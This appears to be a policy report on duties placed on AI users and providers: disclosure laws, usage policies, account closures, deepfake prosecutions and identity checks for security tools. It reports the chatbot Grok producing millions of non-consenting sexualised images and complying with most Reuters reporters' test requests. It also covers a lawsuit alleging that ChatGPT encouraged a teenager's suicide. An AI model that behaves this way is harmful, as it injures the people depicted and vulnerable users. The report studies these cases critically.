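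A consumer who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for a meaningful human review and can have incorrect personal data corrected. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the state's attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must generally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. In November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* still gave the law's starting date as 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

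Enforcement may be lenient at first, since the attorney general has said that the office will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and that nobody has defined those words. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants at least a year's delay, but its complaint about vagueness has some merit, because a small firm can't tell from the promise which mistakes the state will overlook.

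China goes furthest in placing a duty on individuals. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require anyone who posts such content online to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. They forbid people to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels. Platforms must also check a file's metadata for a hidden mark, which the AI provider has to insert. If they find one, they label the post as AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares AI use, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated.

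The Chinese measures also let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user requests it. The provider must first state the user's labelling duty clearly in the user agreement, and must keep a record for at least six months. This moves the task of labelling from the provider to the user, but the record makes the user easier to trace if the content later causes trouble.

India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Large social media platforms must now ask users, before they post, whether the content is synthetic. The rules cover realistic audio and video, but not text or routine editing. The platform must use reasonable technical measures to check the user's answer and must label synthetic content. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its safe harbour, the rule that protects it from liability for what its users post. Users must answer truthfully,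 but the law puts more pressure on the platform.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places its transparency duties on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. Someone who makes a video with a commercial generator is a user, and the Act does not require that person to label it. The government can fine an operator up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failing to notify users that a service relies on generative AI, although it announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

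Article 8 of Japan's 2025 AI act says that citizens shall endeavour to deepen their interest in and understanding of AI, and to cooperate with national and local government policies. The act sets no penalty for failing to do so, and one would be hard to design because a court could not easily judge whether a citizen had taken enough interest in AI.

### Do people disclose their use of AI?

No one can yet say whether deployers obey Article 26, and the EU's labelling duty is only four months old. The best available evidence comes from other settings, where contracts or editorial policies, rather than statutes, often require disclosure.

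In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), He and Bu examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. He and Bu estimated from the papers' text that the use of AI writing tools had risen sharply, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy. They also searched the full text of 164,000 papers. Of the 75,000 published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use.

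That 0.1% is the share of papers that disclosed AI use, not the compliance rate. Many authors will not have used AI, some journals had no policy, and some policies exempt help with grammar. A disclosure made on a submission form may also never appear in the published paper. But even if only one paper in ten had required a disclosure, 76 disclosures in 7,500 papers would be about 1%.

A publisher avoids one of these problems because it can see its own submission forms. The American Association for Cancer Research ran AI-detection software on tens of thousands of manuscripts submitted to its ten journals. *Nature* reported in September 2025 that the software flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024 as probably containing AI-generated text. Fewer than a quarter of the authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required them to. The software can make mistakes, and an abstract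 is only a small part of a paper, but the result is consistent with He and Bu's. It also suggests that authors are more likely to disclose AI use when asked directly at submission than under a general policy, though most still don't.

The legal position is different for political advertising. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, had found 220 election videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Fortune*'s *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The videos ranged from substitutes for stock footage to deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate.

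Many of those campaigns probably broke no law. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write new rules for AI in campaign advertising, so the legal duties come mostly from the states. More than two dozen states have laws on election deepfakes, but these typically cover deceptive depictions of candidates and often apply only in the weeks before a vote. A campaign usually wouldn't have to disclose that it used AI to draw an empty factory, but it might have to disclose a fabricated speech by its opponent, depending on the state and the date. Google and Meta also require political advertisers to disclose realistic altered content, so some campaigns that disclosed nothing may have breached a contract even if they broke no law. Finding out how much of the 70% was illegal would require checking where and when each video ran and whom it showed.

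Audits of social media show that platforms often fail to label AI-generated content when disclosure depends on them noticing it. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported on a test in which it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Only about 30% received a correct label. The same month *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms. The file carried a standard digital record of its origin, but only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and only in the description.

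The *Post*'s test used a single video, so it can't rank the platforms. Indicator's larger sample is more informative, though its mix of tools and posts may not resemble what people normally share. Both tests measure the chance that a dishonest user will go unnoticed, not how many ordinary users are honest. In 2025 that chance was high even when the provider had marked the file.

### Why weak detection defeats disclosure

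Adding a sentence or ticking a box to disclose AI use takes seconds, but it can make others trust the user less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not, and finds that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. People therefore have a reason to keep quiet about using AI unless they expect to be exposed, in which case disclosing it themselves would lose them less trust.

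Suppose a freelance writer would lose $200 in fees by disclosing AI use, and the penalty for hiding it is $5,000. (These figures are invented.) A writer who thinks only about money would disclose if the chance of being caught were above 4%. At a 1% chance, the expected penalty is $50, which is less than the lost fees. A legislator could make the two equal by raising the penalty to $20,000, but that would be out of proportion to the offence, and many writers could not pay it.

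Better detection software is of limited help because it also flags some human writing. Suppose a tool catches 80% of undisclosed AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human writing. Among 10,000 articles, 500 of which contain undisclosed AI text, it would flag 400 correctly and 95 wrongly. If only 100 did, it would flag 80 correctly and 99 wrongly, so most of the flagged writers would be innocent. An editor can use a flag as a reason to ask questions, but a flag would be a poor basis for a fine.

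Marks inserted by the provider are better evidence, because human work does not normally contain them. The EU gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add them, so their effect is not yet known. They will not help much with retyped text or with the output of an open-weight model whose user has switched the marking off. Platforms can also strip marks from images when they process the files. How well a user's duty works will therefore depend heavily on whether providers add marks and platforms preserve them.

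Incomplete labelling may even do harm. Viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI videos may assume that unlabelled videos are real, and people who want to deceive are the most likely to omit the label.

### The case for keeping the duty

A rule that authorities cannot routinely enforce may still be useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agency publishes a fake video of a shop owner insulting customers, and an employee later reveals how it was made. Under a disclosure duty, a regulator needs to show only that the agency used AI to make a realistic video and did not label it. Otherwise, the owner might have to prove that the video was defamatory, and a prosecutor might have to prove that the agency intended to deceive. A false declaration, which a user could make under India's rules, is even easier to prove because the user's answer is on record.

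The duty also places little burden on honest people if it is narrow. Some users will comply simply because a platform asks them a clear question, and the cancer journals' results suggest that a minority do. A platform can then remove an unlabelled deepfake without deciding whether it is true.

One weakness of the argument is that when most people break a rule, officials can choose whom to punish, and they may choose critics of the government. That danger is greater for a duty like China's, which covers everyone who posts AI content, than for one limited to deceptive depictions of real people. Detecting deepfakes of real people also doesn't depend entirely on software, because the person shown knows the video is fake and has a strong reason to complain. But under the EU's rules, that complaint will lead to a penalty for missing disclosure only if whoever made the video was acting professionally.

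## Do bans on harmful use stop it?

A ban on harmful use of AI lets a provider or the police act against the offenders they find, but there is little evidence that bans alone prevent much harm. The best-documented case is the large number of sexual images that the chatbot Grok produced in January 2026. A warning to users made no visible difference, but the volume fell after the provider restricted the product a few days later.

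### What users agree to

For *Terms of (Ab)Use*, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, examined the consumer contracts of six services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. They archived 21 documents in November 2025 and worked through 59 questions for each service. Two people read each contract separately, and an adjudicator helped settle any differences.

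All six contracts made the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and liable if a third party complained about either. None gave guidance on how to meet that responsibility. Each provider could suspend or close a user's account for breaking the rules, but none set out which breaches would lead to which penalty. The providers also refused to promise accuracy, and they could change their services without notice.

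The researchers accept that it may be fair to hold users responsible for inputs, because users choose what to type. Responsibility for outputs is harder to justify, because a model's answer depends on its training, the user's request and hidden instructions from the provider. If the answer reproduces a copyrighted passage, the user can't tell which of these caused it, and can only reword the request and hope for a better result.

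EU law may offer consumers some protection. A contract term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The researchers consider several of the terms potentially unfair and want consumer authorities to investigate. They read only the documents that form part of each contract, so they would have missed advice on a help page. Three of the providers updated their terms or policies soon afterwards, but several of the problems remained, according to the researchers' preliminary check.

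Whether such a contract is reasonable depends largely on what the user promises. Anyone can keep a promise not to request a fake nude picture of a colleague. But even a careful user could unknowingly break a promise that no output will infringe a copyright. Since being careful doesn't help prevent that breach, the promise only determines who pays for it.

Users can comply with most of the bans in providers' current usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026, version of 20 November), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all forbid sexual material involving children, intimate images made without consent, fraud and attempts to bypass safeguards. They differ more on work that may be lawful but carries risks.

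| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | No malicious or abusive activity | No testing without the system owner's permission | No malware, phishing or interference with services |
| Important decisions about people | Human review of high-stakes actions | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure of AI use | Human supervision if a decision could seriously affect someone's rights |
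| Exceptions | Case-by-case approval for partners | Adjusted safeguards for approved users; special terms for some governments | Educational, scientific or artistic work, or substantial public benefit |

Anthropic gives users the most detailed instructions, which partly answers the complaint in *Terms of (Ab)Use*. If a lawyer uses Claude to prepare advice for a client, a qualified person with the authority to change the advice must review it first, and the client must be told that AI helped produce it. These requirements do not apply to internal research and drafting. The instructions are also clear that the security tester may test a system if its owner has authorised it, although Claude's automatic safeguards may still block the work until Anthropic approves the tester for adjusted safeguards.

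A provider can enforce a ban only when it can tell that someone has broken it. It can recognize a request for a sexual image of a child as a breach regardless of who makes it. OpenAI also forbids academic dishonesty and defamation, but a cheating student and a teacher preparing a model answer may type the same request, and OpenAI usually can't know whether an accusation in someone's letter is true. Bans on uses like these mainly serve to state the provider's disapproval.

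### From a flag to a closed account

Enforcement usually begins with software. The methods listed in OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026) include classifiers (programs trained to recognise forbidden content), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Users and outsiders can also report violations. Staff may then review what the software flags, though OpenAI does not promise that they always will.

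The provider then chooses a penalty. OpenAI considers how serious the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before, and it may issue a warning, limit access or close the account. Anthropic can also slow a user's access, and it reserves the right to act on suspicion. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the person's whole Google account. The person could then lose their email and stored photographs as well as the chatbot.

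All three companies accept appeals. OpenAI reverses the penalty if an appeal succeeds, but a wrongly accused user still has to persuade the company that made the mistake. Four of the six contracts in *Terms of (Ab)Use* offered human involvement in decisions to suspend or close an account.

Providers' safeguards also refuse many harmful requests before anyone considers a penalty. Anthropic tells users that a blocked request does not in itself mean they have broken a rule. These refusals make the ban's effect hard to measure, because a user who gives up after one may have been stopped by the filter without ever having read the terms.

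### Counting closed accounts

Anthropic reported closing 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026, January update) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026, July update).

| Period | Accounts closed | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
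| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Closures therefore rose nearly eightfold in half a year. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or a few people may have opened accounts in bulk. The totals can also include accounts that Anthropic closed for other reasons, such as use from a country it does not serve. Anthropic does not break the totals down, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to people trying to cause harm.

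The appeals don't measure the error rate either. About one in ten succeeded in the first half of 2026, compared with about one in thirty in each half of 2025. But there were only 3.5% as many appeals as closures. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each closure, and an honest user might move to another service instead. A 1% error rate would mean 114,000 wrongly closed accounts, almost three times as many as Anthropic restored.

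OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page, which lists that figure, gives no total for closed accounts. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the center in the same period. OpenAI has far more users and offers image generation, so the gap does not show which service is safer.

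OpenAI also reports its moderation in the EU, as the law there requires. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against a single piece of content, so the total number of suspensions would overstate how many people lost access.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Case studies like this can help other companies recognise the same operation, but they can't show whether the people behind it stopped or moved to a model that OpenAI doesn't control.

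The share of banned users who come back would be a more useful statistic. OpenAI's failure to keep one user out has already led to lawsuits. In June 2025 its software flagged a ChatGPT account for what one lawsuit describes as "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI told Canada's minister for AI in a letter that staff had reviewed the account and the company had closed it. OpenAI did not alert the police, because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

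According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the user opened a second account after losing the first and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting. It had detected and reviewed the user's activity and closed the first account, but this did not end the user's access to ChatGPT. Nobody can know whether ending that access would have prevented the attack.

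OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that when the company bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Detection is difficult if a new account requires only another email address. An identity check for flagged users would make returning harder, but it would also intrude on the privacy of people the software had flagged by mistake.

### The terms as a defence in court

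Providers also rely on their terms when someone sues them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI did not intervene even though its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed the death at least partly on Raine's misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited use for self-harm and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI also cited a clause under which people use the service at their own risk, and said ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT as the company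 had programmed it to work. The parents had asked for a jury trial.

OpenAI's rule against use for self-harm may help the company less than it seems to, because the rule is evidence that the company foresaw such use. US product liability law often expects a manufacturer to guard against foreseeable misuse. Minors can also generally cancel their contracts. The terms would be a stronger defence against an adult who deliberately defeated a safeguard and then sued over the result.

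The rule could hardly have prevented the death, because the threat of losing an account is unlikely to deter someone in a suicidal crisis, who needs help. OpenAI could have acted on its own system's flags, whereas the user was the person least able to exercise care. If the court accepted misuse as a complete defence, OpenAI would avoid liability for such deaths without having made another one less likely.

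### Licences for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no user accounts to close, but it can attach conditions to the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy. Users who breach it can lose the right to use the model, but the files on their computers still work.

Some developers use Responsible AI Licenses, standard licences that forbid listed harmful uses and require anyone who passes on the model to impose the same restrictions. McDuff and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences. This figure shows how popular the licences are with developers, but it doesn't show whether users obey them.

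To enforce a licence, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the user and sue, possibly in another country. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). If it does not, the developer may have to rely on contract law, which normally binds only people who accepted the contract and so might not cover someone who received the files from a friend.

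Public examples of developers suing over harmful use are hard to find, and one prominent breach shows why. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's policy prohibited military uses, and the company said this one was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the model, and a lawsuit in China would have had little chance of success. Days later, Meta announced that it would allow US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, so the licence mainly determined which armed forces could use the model openly.

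Sexual deepfakes provide evidence on a larger scale. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Almost all (96%) depicted women, and many were explicitly for sexual images. Most adapted Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image models. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbade harassment, and Civitai, the main hosting site, banned intimate images made without consent.

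Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from the companies that processed its payments. The ban had more effect than the licences, because a hosting site can prevent further downloads by deleting a file. But in July the news site *404 Media* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Users can also avoid restrictions entirely by choosing a model that has none, such as DeepSeek's R1, released under the permissive MIT licence.

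A restrictive licence may still influence companies, because they have lawyers, reputations to protect, and business partners who may ask what models they use. It does almost nothing to stop an anonymous person making fake nude images at home.

### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X made it easy for users to have the chatbot Grok edit a picture that someone had posted. Grok was made by xAI, which also owned X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Many people did this without the woman's consent.

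On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X's safety team repeated the warning and said it removed illegal content, suspended accounts permanently and worked with the police. *Terms of (Ab)Use* cites this response as an example of a provider holding users alone responsible for outputs.

The requests continued. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "undressed" images an hour, Bloomberg reported. The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour.

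Two estimates cover a longer period. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over eleven days from 29 December. It estimated that about three million of the total were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

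The campaign group's broad definition included people in swimwear or underwear. The group did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so some of the three million images may show people who consented or who were already wearing a bikini. Even the lower estimate comes to about 200,000 images a day.

By 9 January, X had limited who could generate images with Grok's account to paying subscribers. *The New York Times* found that this significantly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers.

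The timing suggests that the restrictions worked where the warning had failed, but this was not a controlled experiment. Governments were also pressing X to act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Some users may have lost interest. Restricting access to subscribers also made offenders easier to trace, because X had their payment details. Part of the restriction's effect may therefore have come from making the threat against users more believable.

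The restrictions were also incomplete. In mid-January nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often explaining that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 in a second round at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests. Reuters' sample was small, and it measured how often Grok complied, not how many images people were making. But the refusals show that Grok's provider could have prevented much of this harm with methods its competitors already used.

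The users who asked for these pictures could have avoided the harm most easily, but the provider could reduce the total by changing one product instead of changing how a very large number of strangers behave.

### Prosecuting the people who make deepfakes

Users who break criminal law risk more than losing an account. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic images made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against those that don't.

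The offence is narrower than the Grok episode might suggest. An image counts as intimate only if it shows uncovered intimate parts or sexual conduct, so an edited picture of a woman in a bikini would usually fall outside the Act. The offence also doesn't cover someone who makes an intimate image and keeps it private. It is unclear who "publishes" a picture when a user requests it and Grok's account posts it.

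The Justice Department announced the first conviction under the Act in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty. He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, which were already crimes, so prosecutors might well have convicted him without the new law. The Act does make it easier to prosecute someone whose only offence is publishing a fake image of an adult.

Prosecutors could handle only a tiny fraction of what Grok produced. If one in 1,000 of the three million images it made in eleven days had been a crime under the Act, there would have been 3,000 cases. Criminal law can still deter people if they believe they may be caught, and a victim often has some idea who made the picture. South Korean police, who made sexual deepfakes a priority, arrested 682 people in 2024.

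About 80% of those arrested in South Korea were teenagers. Many teenagers will not know the details of the law or think carefully about the chance of arrest, and few could pay damages. Arrest figures, like counts of closed accounts, also rise with enforcement effort as well as with misuse. Showing that prosecutions reduce harm would require regular victim surveys before and after a law takes effect.

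### The EU's division of duties

The EU's new ban on AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, and it sets different tests for providers and deployers. Systems already on the market are not exempt, as Cooley notes. Breaches of the AI Act's prohibitions can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

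A provider breaks the law by supplying a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the law if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that can be obtained without significant technical modification. The European Parliament and Council's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. A provider must take into account foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards, and correct misuse that it observes or learns about from others.

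A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. If a clothing shop uses an image editor to show swimwear on a model and the editor unexpectedly produces a nude, the shop has not violated the ban, even if the provider should have installed a filter. This duty is much more realistic than the one in the six contracts, because people can control what they try to make more reliably than what a model produces.

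The provider's duty is harder to define for open-weight models. While legislators were drafting the ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin research and campaign group, argued that it should cover only systems without adequate safeguards and warned that it might go too far for open-source AI. The final text largely follows that approach. A developer who trained a model to refuse should be safe if someone else retrains it extensively to remove the refusals. The dispute will be over easier changes, since a downloaded model may need only a small add-on file to produce images of a particular person.

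The ban also leaves out many of the people who make these images. Someone who makes one for purely private reasons is not a deployer, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and publicly sharing such images by June 2027, but it does not require them to punish someone who never shares the image. The ban also doesn't cover pictures that reveal no intimate parts, which would exclude many of Grok's bikini images.

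The provider's duty is easier to enforce in one respect, because a regulator can test a product by typing in requests, as the Reuters reporters did, without tracing any users. It can then repeat the test after the provider claims to have fixed the problem.

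## Should users have to prove who they are?

An identity check can help a provider keep out people it has banned, and it gives the police a name if something goes wrong. But a passport doesn't show what its holder plans to do. Identity checks are therefore easiest to justify for a few dangerous capabilities, where the provider can also ask about the user's employer and work. They are much harder to justify for everyday chatbot use.

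### What a check establishes

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a typical procedure. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them.

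Examining the document helps show whether it is genuine, and comparing it with the selfie helps show whether the person holding the phone is the document's owner. The selfie has to be live because a thief could otherwise submit a photograph of the victim. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data may include facial geometry templates, measurements that software uses to compare faces.

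Identity checks don't establish a user's intent, or whether a network's owner has agreed to a security test. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an intruder who wants to exploit them.

### OpenAI's trusted access for security work

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work on its own for hours or days. The scheme let people who proved their identity get past some of the company's filters, which were also blocking legitimate security work. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that users could prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, but had to apply separately for the best tools. In April, OpenAI announced new tiers and planned to admit thousands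 of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and since August it has had two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks on systems and advanced research into their flaws. At the end of November 2026, the tiers worked as follows.

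| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
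| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. A freelance security tester can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but usually not from the more capable GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI has been more cautious with Astra because of its capabilities. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met its "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Under the right conditions, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. OpenAI at first gave full access to a small group that included the US government, and said it would later extend access through Blue.

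Proving their identity gets users little extra help with the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests for help with tasks such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offered only through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI therefore reserves the riskiest help for users who have passed a further review. The test left out the routine work for which OpenAI designed Blue, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for that work.

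### The duties that come with access

Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and only within the limits of that permission. For example, a tester authorised to attack a client's website may not also attack the client's payroll system. Approved users may not resell their access, build it into a product for customers or share it with outsiders.

Honest users can easily meet these duties, because a tester knows what the client has agreed to. OpenAI monitors use but can't see that agreement, so it may miss a breach. Resale may be easier to notice if many people start using one account.

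An approved account is also worth stealing. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) therefore required individuals with access to the most permissive cyber models to use phishing-resistant sign-in from 1 June 2026. They must replace their password with a passkey or a physical security key, which works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page cannot capture it. They also cannot recover the account by email or text message, or have OpenAI's support staff restore it. Organisations may instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing. Since 1 September, every individual in Daybreak has needed a physical key.

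Using a security key is one of the more realistic duties to place on users. Keys are cheap, OpenAI can automatically confirm that a user has one, and they protect against a common method of account theft. They don't stop an approved user from misusing the account or willingly lending it to someone else.

Applicants whom OpenAI turns away have little recourse. In August, OpenAI offered no retries or appeals after a failed identity check, and its support staff could not override the result or explain it. The company also removed some individuals from Blue because of an error in its process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. A freelance tester could lose work because of such mistakes.

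### Anthropic's restricted releases

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving about 40 organisations access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for wide release. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. A provider can examine 40 organisations far more carefully than thousands of individuals, but a small hospital also has a network to defend and is unlikely to be included.

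The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two models were the same underlying system. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a limited group with some of those safeguards removed. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers at first.

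In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both Claude models for foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. It restored access on 1 July, according to *Lawfare*. Checking every account holder's passport might not have been enough to comply. Many requests come through other companies' software, and Anthropic may never deal with the person who typed them.

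### Checks on ordinary users

OpenAI's checks on other users depend on what they want to do. Since April 2025, developers have had to verify their organisation to use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Someone from the organisation has to show a government ID, and each ID could be used for only one organisation every 90 days.

OpenAI relies mainly on age estimation for ChatGPT users, a system it began rolling out in January 2026. Software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age they gave, how long the account has existed and when they are usually active. If it concludes that the user is a minor, or is unsure, ChatGPT restricts content such as sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. Adults the software misjudges can lift the restrictions by verifying their age through Persona.

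Most adults therefore never have to show a document, but OpenAI has to analyse everyone's behaviour instead. Even a low error rate would also affect many people. If ChatGPT had a billion adult users and the software mistook 1% of them for minors, ten million people would have to accept a children's version or prove their age.

Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, for what it called "a few use cases", according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Since 8 July, its privacy policy for consumer accounts has covered requests to confirm age or identity, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic may make a request when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine security checks. It may also do so after unauthorised resale of access or a login from a country it does not serve, according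 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

### The Russian passport complaints

In October 2026, users with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after an identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a country Anthropic serves. He had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One published a message in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" of violations but did not say which rule he had broken.

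Anthropic has confirmed that it checks some users' identities and may close an account afterwards. In June, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed possible reasons for closure, including opening the account from an unsupported location and being under 18. By August the company had replaced that list with a more general statement. It had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza reported them, and it has not confirmed that a Russian passport leads to a ban. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans.

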